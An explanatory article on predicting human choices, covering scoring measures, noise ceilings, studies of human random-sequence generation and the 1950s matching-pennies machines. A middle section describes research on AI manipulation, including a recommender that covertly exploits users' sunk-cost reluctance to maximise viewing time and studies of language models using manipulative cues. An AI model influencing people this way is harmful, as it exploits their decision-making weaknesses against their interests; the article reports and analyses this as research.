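# How well machines predict human choices, and how far prediction makes manipulation possible

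## What does it mean to predict a choice, and how is success measured?

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists all study how well a person or machine can tell in advance what someone will do when several options are open, such as which of two gambles they will take, whether they will accept an offer, or whether they will call heads or tails. In the 1950s engineers built relay machines that beat people at a coin-guessing game by detecting habits in their play. Researchers now train language models on millions of recorded decisions to predict a much wider range of choices. People are partly predictable, sometimes even when they are trying to be random and lose money if they fail.

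Predicting human choices is of scientific interest because a good theory of decision-making should predict decisions. It also worries people, because a system that predicts what they will do might be used to profit from their choices or steer them. How far this is possible depends in part on how good the predictions are, and the usual ways of scoring predictions give surprisingly different impressions of the same predictor.

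### Matching pennies

The simplest setting for predicting a choice is matching pennies, a game for two players. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, then both reveal their coins at the same time. One player (the matcher) wins if the coins match, and the other (the mismatcher) wins if they differ. With a stake of 1, the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1.

No fixed choice is safe in this game. If the mismatcher always shows heads, the matcher can show heads too and win every round. The mismatcher then does better by switching to tails, the matcher follows, and the cycle repeats. Players can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability q. The matcher then earns an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 per round by showing heads, and 1 − 2q by showing tails. Heads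 is the better reply when q is above one half, and tails when it is below. When q is exactly one half, both replies earn zero on average. The same calculation for the mismatcher shows that the matcher must also show heads with probability one half. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This game has only one, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

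In matching pennies, a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent, even one who always shows heads. To beat that opponent on average, the player has to favour one side. Game theorists call it exploitation when a player departs from equilibrium play to profit from a regularity in the other player's choices. But favouring one side is also a regularity, which a more skilled opponent can exploit in turn.

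To stay unpredictable over many rounds, a player has to show each side half the time and make each choice independent of everything that came before it. Someone who alternates heads and tails shows each side equally often but loses every round once the opponent notices the pattern.

### What a hit rate of 60% is worth

The simplest measure of a predictor is its hit rate, the share of choices it gets right. In matching pennies, a predictor wins one coin when it guesses the other player's choice correctly and loses one when it doesn't, so a predictor with hit rate p earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 coins a round. At a hit rate of 60%, it earns an average of 0.20 coins a round, or 20 coins in a hundred rounds.

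The same opponent's choices, which a predictor can call correctly 60% of the time, are close to random by the standard measure, entropy. For a choice between two options, entropy runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (a fair coin). A 60/40 choice has 0.971 bits, about 97% of the maximum.

Scores for probability forecasts look just as unimpressive. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, one such score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, while the best possible forecaster of a 60/40 choice says 0.6 and scores 0.24. A third measure, log loss, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the choice actually made. Lower is again better, and the best possible forecaster scores 0.673, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing.

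| Hit rate | Winnings per round, stake 1 | Entropy (bits) | Best log loss | Best squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.2500 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.993 | 0.688 | 0.2475 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.971 | 0.673 | 0.2400 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.811 | 0.562 | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.0900 |

The reason for the mismatch is a little algebra. Write the hit rate as one half plus an edge d. Winnings are 2d. The best squared error is 1/4 − d², and log loss improves by roughly 2d² when the edge is small. Money grows in proportion to the edge while the scores improve with its square, and the square of a small number is tiny. Anyone who reads "squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.24" as "nothing to see here" would be giving away a fifth of the stake every round. (The table assumes that every choice is equally predictable. If some rounds are easy to call and others hopeless, the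 same average squared error goes with a lower hit rate.)

Log loss does have one advantage over the hit rate, because it depends on how confident the forecasts are. Two models that always guess heads against our 60/40 opponent will both be right 60% of the time. But if one of them gives heads a probability of 95%, its log loss is 1.23, far worse than the 0.693 it would get by forecasting 50% each time. This hardly matters in matching pennies, where only the guess counts, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding how much to stake on a forecast.

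Hit rates also need to be compared with the rate that sensible guessing would achieve, which is 50% only when two options are equally popular. If 80% of shoppers take the cheaper of two brands, always predicting the cheaper one is right 80% of the time without any insight into individual shoppers.

A predictor can also score above 50% by luck. Over n rounds of guessing a fair coin, the hit rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and the usual threshold for ruling out chance is 1.96 standard errors above 50%. A predictor with a true hit rate of 55% needs about 385 rounds for its average score to reach that threshold, while one with a true rate of 60% needs about 97. Even with 385 rounds, roughly half of trials of the 55% predictor would fall short, because scores vary around the average. An 80% chance of reaching the threshold takes about 780 rounds. A small edge over a few dozen rounds is therefore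 very weak evidence of predictive skill.

### The best anyone could do

No method can predict everything people do from the information available. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach with given information. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two forecasters who are both right 55% of the time. That is strikingly good for predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise or fall, but terrible for predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the Sun and planets, because the ceiling there is much higher.

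The ceiling on accuracy depends on the information available as well as on the people. The same economists looked at data in which subjects stated the lowest sure payment they would take in place of a lottery. Predictions based only on the lottery's prizes and odds could achieve a squared error of 65.58 at best. When the researchers also sorted subjects into three groups by their answers to five other lotteries, the best achievable error fell to 55.45, because part of what had looked like noise was a difference between people. The two figures come from somewhat different test sets, so the comparison is rough.

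Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy with a lookup table. For each distinct situation in the data, the table stores the average of what people did and uses it as the forecast for the next person in that situation. With enough data per situation, no rule can do better. With too little, the averages are distorted by chance. In one of their data sets, people typed strings of eight made-up coin flips, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, which makes 128 situations. On all 21,975 strings, the table's squared error was 0.2441. On a random tenth of them, it was 0.2592, worse than the 0.25 from predicting "one half" every time.

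Another approach estimates the ceiling from the disagreement between people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people judge the similarity of faces, gives the ceiling an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound comes from predicting each participant's rankings with the average of everyone's, which inflates the score because the average includes the participant's own rankings. The lower bound comes from predicting them with the average of the other participants' rankings.

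Estimates of the noise ceiling can be unreliable, which weakens claims that a model has reached it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines classifiers that predict which emotion human readers will see in a text. It computes a ratio meant to reach 1 when a classifier has reached its ceiling. For the same classifier error, the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimation method, so a researcher could conclude either that the classifier still had room to improve or that it had none.

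Given a ceiling, a theory's performance can be put on a scale. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in a set of choices that a given theory captures. Fudenberg and colleagues define it as

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

Suppose guessing gives a squared error of 0.25, the lowest achievable error is 0.24, and a theory of how people call coin flips has an error of 0.246. The theory removes 1.6% of the total error, but its completeness is 40%, because it removes 0.004 of the 0.010 that can be removed. When the economists applied this measure to real theories, completeness was low for imitation coin flips and high for simple lotteries.

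When completeness is low, researchers can look for patterns that the theory missed, but when it is high, further gains have to come from new information, such as response times or the person's earlier choices. A completeness figure holds only for the information and data set used, and changing either can change it a lot.

A theory with enough adjustable parameters can also score well by imitating the lookup table, but it could do so for almost any behaviour, including behaviour no human has ever shown. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that the good fit of such a theory is no evidence of its relevance. A second measure, restrictiveness, addresses this problem. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang compute it by fitting a model to artificial data sets and averaging its errors. A model that fits made-up behaviour badly and real behaviour well has captured something about how people actually behave.

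### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Suppose 60% of a group choose a gamble over a sure payment. This could happen because every member takes the gamble six times out of ten, or because 60% of the members always take it and the rest never do. A forecast that 60% will gamble is perfectly accurate in both cases, and the best possible hit rate for predicting a stranger's choice is also 60% in both. With a record of each person's past choices, however, a predictor can be right every time in the second case, but still only 60% of the time in the first.

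Asking everybody the same question twice would tell the groups apart. Members of the first would repeat their own answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while members of the second would always repeat theirs. Real groups combine both patterns. In the model in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), people differ both in what they prefer and in how noisily they act on it, and the frequencies in a group's choices reflect both.

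Researchers who run prediction contests keep the tasks separate for this reason. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition to predict choices between pairs of money lotteries. Participants faced each pair 25 times. In one track, teams predicted how often, on average, people would pick an option in 60 new problems. In the other, they predicted specific individuals' decisions in problems for which other people's choices were already public.

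Plonsky and colleagues measure how good an average forecast is by its "equivalent number of observations", which is how many people one would have to watch before their average predicted the next person better than the model does. The winner of the first track scored 23.7. If individual behaviour has variance σ², predicting a stranger from the average of n people gives an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/n, and no forecast for a stranger can avoid the σ² term. A model that scores about 24 therefore has an avoidable error of about σ²/24. It forecasts a crowd's average very well, but nearly all the uncertainty about the next person remains. Headlines about machines that "predict human behaviour" often rest on accurate forecasts of averages, but lead readers to think that machines can predict what an individual will do.

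### Predicting, changing, manipulating

Being able to predict a choice does not imply being able to change it. A firm may know with near certainty which customers will renew a subscription and have no idea whether a discount would change anyone's decision. Changing a choice requires knowing the treatment effect, which is the difference an action makes compared with what the person would have done without it. A record of past choices may not show this. Prediction can still be profitable, as in matching pennies, where the predictor wins the opponent's money by adjusting its own move without changing the opponent's choice.

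Manipulation is only one way to change a choice; a friend's good advice can change one too. Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on what distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities", and defines online manipulation as using information technology to do so. Influence is covert when its targets are unaware of it and could not easily become aware. Under this definition, deception is one kind of manipulation, but persuasion and coercion are not, because they offer reasons or remove options openly. Nutrition labels are not manipulation either. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, although Susser and colleagues allow that the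 benefit may justify it.

That definition assumes somebody who intends the influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are concerned with cases where no human does. Their example is a recommender system trained to maximise viewing time, for which the best policy might be to draw users into a long video series and rely on their reluctance to abandon something they have already put hours into. No engineer need have planned it. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes:

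- incentives: whether influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training
- intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence serves its objective, which they separate from any claim about a mind
- covertness: how far people are unaware of what the system is doing to them
- harm: whether people end up worse off than they would have been

They don't give a single definition because every axis has problems. Harm, for instance, has to be measured against a baseline, which is hard to set because people's views shift even without a recommender. They also note that a recommender can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because that can help keep them engaged. Influence would then serve to improve prediction, whereas the usual worry is that prediction makes influence possible.

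Both groups rely heavily on concealment, which I think is the weakest point in their accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation and are hard to miss. Carroll and colleagues would class influence that people notice and do not assent to as coercion, but a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone can still say no. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion, while others treat it as trickery that induces faulty beliefs or emotions.

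Definitions also differ on whether manipulation has to succeed or do damage. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes process harm, which is present in any attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". In the study's experiments, with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed what people believed or did. Regulators could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system, depending on whether they measured cues or damage.

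The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends. A workable definition of manipulation for comparing experiments is influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making or hides what is being done, as distinct from giving reasons or open incentives. This covers guilt trips as well as hidden nudges. The definition doesn't require harm, because an experiment may show that a system changed people's choices in these ways without showing whether it left them worse off.

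## How random are people when they try to be random?

If a player of matching pennies chose heads and tails as randomly as a fair coin, no opponent could gain an advantage. Psychologists have studied for decades how close people come to this, mostly by asking volunteers to make up a random sequence with no opponent involved.

### The task and the habits it reveals

In the most common version of the task, volunteers say or click a digit from 1 to 9 every second or so, in time with a metronome, for several minutes. Experimenters usually explain randomness by asking them to imagine drawing a number from a hat, putting it back and shuffling before the next draw. In the coin version, volunteers write down the results of imaginary tosses.

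Nobody can tell for certain from a sequence whether a person made it up, since a fair coin is as likely to produce HTHTHTHT as any other string of eight flips. But some features turn up more often in human sequences than in random ones. This invented string of 20 flips has several of them:

**H T H H T** T **H T H H T** H T T **H T H H T** T

The sequence switches between heads and tails 13 times out of a possible 19, while a fair coin averages 9.5 switches. No run is longer than two, although 98% of fair 20-flip sequences contain a run of at least three. Heads and tails come up ten times each, which happens in only 18% of fair sequences. A favourite pattern, shown in bold, appears three times, while a fair coin would produce it on average once in every two sequences of this length.

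Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, collected strings of eight imaginary coin flips from 471 people, who switched between heads and tails 52.7% of the time. Their choices also depended on more than the last flip. They tended to continue an alternating pattern, choosing heads 60% of the time after tails-heads-tails and tails 56% of the time after heads-tails-heads.

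When people try to choose randomly among nine digits, they rarely repeat a digit immediately, they often put neighbours such as 7 and 6 together, and they cycle through the whole set too quickly, favouring digits they haven't used for a while. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) compared sequences of 200 digits from each of 830 adults with digits derived from atmospheric noise. The measure that best separated the two was how often a digit came back three places later, as in 6-1-3-6. People do this so rarely that the measure alone sorted human from random sequences correctly 96% of the time. In their first 20 digits, people also used the nine digits more evenly than chance would, but this difference disappeared over the full 200. Volunteers who had studied probability came somewhat closer to randomness but still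 fell well short of it.

### Personal patterns

A predictor can use each person's own habits as well as the habits everybody shares. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, asked 20 students each for two runs of 300 digits, seven minutes apart, and used each run to predict the other. Their program scores every short pattern by how often it, or a similar pattern, occurs in the run it learns from. It measures similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one pattern into the other. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a digit, or swaps two neighbouring digits, so 2-1-9-6 and 2-9-1-6 are one edit apart. To predict the digit after 2-1-9, the program compares the scores of 2-1-9-1 through 2-1-9-9 and picks the last digit of the highest-scoring pattern.

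Guessing the next digit at random would be right 11% of the time. Knowing only which digit a student used most raised accuracy to 14%, and taking the previous seven digits into account raised it to 27% on average. With those seven digits, accuracy ranged from about 14% for the least predictable student to about 45% for the most predictable. The program that made these predictions could also tell students apart. Given one run of digits, it could identify which of two others came from the same student with at best 88% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

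Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) extended the second result in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*. They collected two sequences of 300 digits from each of 115 adults, 40 minutes apart, and measured how alike any two sequences were. This measure separated pairs by the same person from pairs by different people with an AUC (area under the curve) of 96.5%. In other words, given a random pair of each kind, the measure has a 96.5% chance of rating the same-person pair as more alike, compared with 50% for guessing.

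That is impressive, but it isn't enough to identify one person in a large group. If a wrong candidate looks like a better match than the true author 3.5% of the time, about four of the 114 other participants would, on average, look like better matches.

How often each person used each digit was enough to identify them with an AUC of 91.8%, even though the instructions asked for all digits equally often. Using pairs of digits raised this to about 94%, even when the researchers counted only exact matches. Longer patterns helped only if the method allowed small differences between patterns. With exact matches alone, six-digit patterns were no better than guessing, presumably because people so rarely repeat six digits exactly.

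Schulz and colleagues also checked whether people used numbers they knew by heart. A person's birth date appeared about as often in their own sequence as in other people's. The same was true of phone numbers and postcodes, though the researchers had these for only 20 participants. They conclude that each person has an individual procedure for producing digits.

The evidence that these patterns last is weaker than the word "fingerprint" suggests. Only 20 people came back after a week. Identification was then slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant, and Schulz and colleagues concede that a real decline might not show up in so small a group. In *Random behavior is stable across tasks and time*, Boger, Yousif and colleagues argue for a broader kind of stability and report that their results hold even when they exclude no participants.

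A high average hit rate doesn't require a library of personal patterns, however. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, fitted a model with just three numbers per person to the sequences of their 830 volunteers. It gives each digit a weight of

exp(ε·r + δ·d + β·log₂ g),

where r is 1 if the digit would repeat the last one and 0 otherwise, d is its distance from the last one on the keypad, and g is the number of turns since the person last used it. A digit's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all nine weights. Negative values of ε and δ mean that a person avoids repeats and prefers neighbours, and a positive β means that digits become more likely the longer they have waited. The average β was 0.77, so doubling a digit's wait roughly doubles its weight.

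With only the first two terms, the model predicted the next digit 15.9% of the time. Adding the third term raised this to 26.5%, almost exactly the pattern-matching program's average for the 20 students. The comparison is rough, because Angelike and Musch scored the model on the same sequences they had fitted it to. Still, it suggests that one common habit, stronger in some people than in others, could account for most of the program's average hit rate.

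### Predicting the eighth flip

The results for coin flips sound far less impressive. Kleinberg and colleagues gave volunteers 30 seconds to type each string of eight flips and promised to pay only those whose strings a computer couldn't confidently identify as human. They then excluded everyone who had typed the same string more than five times. Their main test was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven.

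The lookup table described in the previous section gives the best achievable score. In this first version of the analysis, its squared error was 0.2439, compared with 0.25 for always giving a probability of one half. Using the first seven flips to predict the eighth therefore reduces the error by at most 0.0061, or 2.4%.

Squared error makes this predictability look smaller than it is. The average edge over guessing can be as large as the square root of 0.0061, or 0.078, so the hit rate could be as high as 58%. At matching pennies, the predictor would win up to 0.16 coins a round.

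Kleinberg and colleagues then asked how much of the predictable part existing theories capture. They adapted two models by economists. In the first, by Matthew Rabin, people behave as though drawing flips from an urn with equal numbers of heads and tails, without putting them back, so that each head makes the next one less likely. Somebody refills the urn at random moments. In the second, by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, the chance of heads on the next flip is

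0.5 − α(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …),

where x₁ is the latest flip, x₂ the one before it and so on, with heads counting as +1 and tails as −1. The number α sets how strongly people lean against their recent choices, and δ sets how fast earlier flips lose their influence.

The first model had an error of 0.2494, which makes it 10% complete, and the second had an error of 0.2492, which makes it 13% complete. In another test, the models classified whole strings as coming from a person or a random generator, and the better model was 15% complete.

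The models fail mainly because they combine information badly, rather than because they use the wrong information. A machine-learning method given the features psychologists already knew about, such as the number of heads and the lengths of runs, captured 93% of the predictable variation in the eighth flip. A version restricted to two branching points, about as simple as the economists' models, still captured 38%. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the number of heads among the first seven flips alone captured 59%, while the exact order of the last four captured only 36%. People seem to keep a rough tally over the whole string, which a theory that gives the most weight to the latest flips misses.

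These figures might have reflected some quirk of typing H and T, so Kleinberg and colleagues also used the table built from coin flips to predict strings for an imaginary coin marked "r" and "2", and strings that students had written for an older experiment. The table worked at least as well on both, and the two economic models never exceeded 20% completeness. The result was similar for professional baseball umpires, who tend to avoid long runs of the same call. The Rabin and Vayanos model captured 21% of what could be predicted about an umpire's next call from the previous five.

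### Why digits look more predictable than coins

The results of these two lines of research seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. In the first, a machine correctly predicted 45% of the "random" choices made by the single most predictable student, compared with a baseline of 11%. In the second, theories explained 15% of a barely detectable pattern. That 15% measures how much the theories capture, and it would be just as low if people were highly predictable in ways the theories had missed.

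Nine options also leave more room for habit than two. Someone who never reuses any of their last five digits has only four left to choose from, so a blind guess among those four is right 25% of the time. With a coin, someone who never repeated the last flip would have to alternate forever, and almost everyone can see that this isn't random.

The remaining difference is that the student experiment's predictor learned from each person's own digits, while the table for coin flips pooled everybody's strings. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016), in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, measured how much this matters. They reanalysed the older experiment with students, in which 30 people had each invented 1,000 coin tosses, and fitted a model that predicts each toss from the preceding ones. In the pooled data, the latest toss seemed to have little effect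 on the next one. When they fitted the model to each person separately, the latest toss had a considerable effect for 20 of the 30. Some of these 20 tended to switch and others to repeat, so the two habits cancelled out in the average.

The model was wrong 46% of the time when it had learned only from other people, and 39% of the time when it had learned from the same person's earlier tosses. In matching pennies, those error rates would mean winning 0.08 and 0.22 coins a round. People's habits were fairly steady over the 1,000 tosses, and about 500 were enough to learn them. More flexible pattern-matching did no better, which suggests that little else in a person's past tosses could improve the predictions.

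| Study | Choices | What the predictor learned from | Chance | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | digits 1–9 | another run by the same person | 11% | 27% |
| Angelike and Musch | digits 1–9 | three habits fitted to each person | 11% | 26% |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | coin flips | other strings from the whole group | 50% | at most 58% |
| Shteingart and Loewenstein | coin flips | other people | 50% | 54% |
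| Shteingart and Loewenstein | coin flips | the same person | 50% | 61% |

So a coin-flipper is less exposed than a digit-caller, but far from safe once an opponent has a few hundred flips to learn from.

### Memory limits and mistaken beliefs

Psychologists have long regarded acting randomly as hard mental work. According to the British psychologist Alan Baddeley, people run through small routines, such as counting upwards, keep an eye on the output, and change routine when it starts to look regular. This takes working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it. In their reviews, Angelike and Musch support this view by citing studies in which people did worse while doing a second task, and studies in which people with brain injuries or schizophrenia produced more stereotyped sequences.

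Memory can't be the full explanation, though. According to Angelike and Musch, people avoid immediate repeats to about the same degree regardless of how fast they go or how much else they have on their minds. Individual patterns are also hard to explain by memory. A poor memory might make someone less random overall, but Schulz and colleagues argue that a few differences in mental capacity could not produce so many separate likes and dislikes.

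Another explanation is that people have the wrong idea of randomness. Gamblers often believe that after several heads, tails is "due", and both economic models include this mistake. People's habit of returning to digits they haven't used for a while fits this belief well. But Schulz and colleagues explicitly told their participants that each digit should be independent of the others, and still found patterns characteristic of each person.

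The coin data also fit this theory poorly. If people think a change is due, they should be most likely to switch after a long run. In a 1997 experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues use for comparison, people switched 70% of the time after three identical flips. In Kleinberg and colleagues' own, much larger data set, people switched only 52% of the time after such a run, less than the 60% who switched to heads after tails-heads-tails. Shteingart and Loewenstein found that students switched less often than a fair coin after long runs. People may still believe that a change is due, but something else must be counteracting that belief.

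### Sampling with momentum

More recently, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, proposed that people who try to be random use the same mental process that they use for estimating and imagining things. They suggest that this process resembles local sampling, which statisticians often use to draw values from a complicated distribution. The method starts at one value, proposes a small step, and accepts it more readily if it leads to a more probable value. In the long run the values follow the right distribution, but each one is close to the last. They suggest that people also tend to keep moving in the same direction, which is the "momentum".

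The researchers tested this by asking 20 people to call out random heights of British men or women. In one round, they were asked to make every height equally likely, and in the other, to make each height as common as it really is. Most people called out middling heights more often when trying to match real heights. That is hard to explain if they were only trying to suppress habits and be unpredictable. Their sequences also had the usual flaws. Successive heights were 10 cm apart on average, compared with 18 cm when the researchers shuffled the same answers, and the sequence changed direction 47% of the time instead of 65%.

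Small steps alone would produce fewer turns, because someone moving slowly across a range takes a while to reach the end. But in the middle of the range, a sampler with no tendency to keep going in the same direction should turn back about half the time, and people did so only 41% of the time. In a second experiment, volunteers learned syllables arranged in a row and then tried to call them out at random. They showed the same reluctance to turn, which old habits are unlikely to explain because the syllables were new to them.

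Castillo and colleagues compared several versions of local sampling with a computer model of Baddeley's routines. Local sampling fit 14 of the 20 people best when all heights were equally likely, and 15 when heights followed their real distribution. For the row of syllables, the routines model fit 19 of the 20 people best, largely because local sampling produces many more repeats than people do. The researchers reply that they had generously allowed this model to have routines for brand-new material. That is a fair point about the theory, but local sampling still produces too many repeats. Momentum also didn't appear in every setting. When the syllables were in a grid instead of a row, people turned at the centre as often as chance would predict.

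*Noise in Cognition*, a review of this research, describes further evidence for local sampling. When people generate random examples of things they know from experience, such as American football scores, the results reflect even fine details of the real frequencies. These findings make local sampling a good candidate explanation for how people generate heights, digits and other things that come in an order. It explains much less about how they make up coin flips, which have no order to move through in small steps or in a steady direction.

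### Randomness through a short window

The last explanation partly defends human intuition. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that people see only short stretches of random events and can hold only about four in mind at a time. In 20 fair coin flips viewed through a sliding window of four, HHHH appears exactly as often as HHHT on average, just over once. But HHHH is missing from slightly more than half of such sequences, while HHHT is missing from only a quarter. This is because appearances of HHHH can overlap, so that five heads in a row contain it twice, while appearances of HHHT can't. HHHH therefore turns up in fewer sequences, but more often in those where it appears. A person who remembers only whether a pattern turned up has good grounds for thinking that long runs are rare.

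The researchers had 12 students watch 600 random ones and zeros, then produce 600 of their own in blocks of 20. The students' average counts showed the usual bias, with runs of four appearing about 0.7 times per block when chance would give 1.06. But the share of blocks containing each four-digit pattern at least once was very close to that of truly random sequences, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 16 patterns. The match held for patterns of up to five digits but not six.

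In a second experiment, 72 people produced sequences before and after watching a random source. In a simple model fitted to their sequences, the chance of breaking a run of three was about 76% before and 62% after, compared with 50% for a fair coin. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is temporary and that experience can reduce it. But everyone watched the random source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of watching from the effect of practice.

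Warren and colleagues accept that people still depart from ideal randomness, but argue that this is a sensible response to limited experience. That may well explain the intuition, but it doesn't make people any harder to exploit in matching pennies. An opponent who knows that a player prefers to break runs can bet on tails after the player has chosen heads three times, whereas a fair coin would still be equally likely to land either way.

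## How do simple machines beat people at matching pennies?

To profit from an opponent's habits, a player has to discover them during the game. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy does this by judging character, and wins all his schoolmates' marbles at a guessing game much like matching pennies. He reasons that a simpleton who has just won with an even number of marbles will switch to odd, while a slightly cleverer boy will think of switching, decide it is too obvious, and stay with even.

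In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, each built a machine that replaced this judgement with a little counting. Both men worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. Hagelbarger built his machine first, and Shannon's was simpler. Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) presents his machine as a step towards computers that adjust to changing conditions, which a telephone company with many different customers might find useful.

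### Hagelbarger's machine

SEER played the matcher. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes its workings in detail. Before each round, SEER sorted the state of play into one of eight situations, based on three facts: whether it had won or lost the round before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it had won or lost the last round.

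SEER kept a counter for each situation, starting at zero. After each round, it added one to that situation's counter if repeating its previous choice would have won, and subtracted one if switching would have won. A positive count favored repeating, and a negative count favored switching. The counter stopped at +3 and −3 so that new evidence could always overturn old evidence.

SEER also stored whether it had won or lost its last two rounds in each situation, and this determined how far it followed the counter:

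- after two wins, it always followed the counter
- after one win and one loss, it followed the counter with odds of three to one
- after two losses, it chose at random with equal odds

The last rule protected the machine against opponents who had changed their habits or worked out what it was doing.

### Shannon's smaller machine

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations but described them from the player's side. In one situation from his 1953 memo, which the website Boing Boing quotes at length, the player wins, makes the same choice again, and loses. The player may then repeat that choice or switch.

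The machine stored only the player's last two responses in each situation. If they were the same, it predicted that the player would respond that way again. If they differed, or if the situation had not yet come up twice, it chose at random.

Here is how the rule works against an imaginary player who always repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss. The machine wins when the coins match.

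| Round | Situation (player's side) | Responses stored for it | Machine | Player | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | T (random) | H | player |
| 2 | – | – | H (random) | H | machine |
| 3 | won, same, lost | none | H (random) | T | player |
| 4 | lost, switched, won | none | T (random) | T | machine |
| 5 | won, same, lost | switch | H (random) | H | machine |
| 6 | lost, switched, lost | none | T (random) | T | machine |
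| 7 | lost, switched, lost | switch | T (random) | H | player |
| 8 | lost, switched, won | same | H (random) | H | machine |
| 9 | won, same, lost | switch, switch | T (predicted) | T | machine |
| 10 | lost, switched, lost | switch, switch | H (predicted) | H | machine |
| 11 | lost, switched, lost | switch, switch | T (predicted) | T | machine |

The machine has no information to use in the first eight rounds, and wins five of them by luck. In round 9, the player faces a situation in which the machine has already recorded two switches. The player switches again and loses, because the machine predicted it. From then on the player keeps losing, because the player switches after every loss and the machine predicts every switch. The player can break this pattern by repeating a choice after a loss. That wins the round and leaves the machine with two different responses on record, so it goes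 back to choosing at random the next time the situation comes up.

### How well the machines did

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. That advantage is small, but over so many rounds it is more than six standard errors above chance. At a stake of one coin per round, the machine would have finished 641 coins ahead.

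There is much less evidence on Shannon's machine. A South China Morning Post review of William Poundstone's book *How to Predict the Unpredictable* reports that the machine beat everyone who played it with only 16 bits of memory, the amount needed to store two responses for each of eight situations. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) repeats Poundstone's story that Shannon was the one person who did beat it. Neither account gives the number of players or rounds, so we can't tell from them whether Shannon's machine did better against people than SEER's 53.3%.

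The Bell Labs engineers built a third machine to act as umpire and had the first two play several thousand games against each other. Hagelbarger reported that the smaller machine won "about 55-45".

Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, playing ten games of 200 rounds. After 50 rounds, SEER was ahead in three games. After 100 rounds, Shannon's machine led in all ten, with an average score of 55.8 to 44.2, and after 200 the average was 112.8 to 87.2. These results are close to the original, although nobody knows exactly how the original games were scored.

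Hagelbarger credited the small machine's agility, which the two rules explain. Suppose an opponent who has always repeated in some situation begins to switch. Shannon's machine loses once, plays one round at random, and then starts predicting switches. A SEER counter that has reached its limit needs four rounds in that situation to change sign. SEER's other memory limits its losses by making it play more randomly after them, but SEER still takes longer to exploit the new habit. This delay is a large handicap against another machine that keeps changing its play, but it may matter less against people, whose habits are fairly steady.

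### Looking further back

Relays were expensive, so both machines could use only the last few moves to make a prediction. A computer can search the whole game for earlier points that resemble the current one. Suppose a player has chosen H T T H T T H T. The last two choices, H T, have appeared twice before, and T followed both times, so the natural prediction is T. The recent choices used for the search are called the context.

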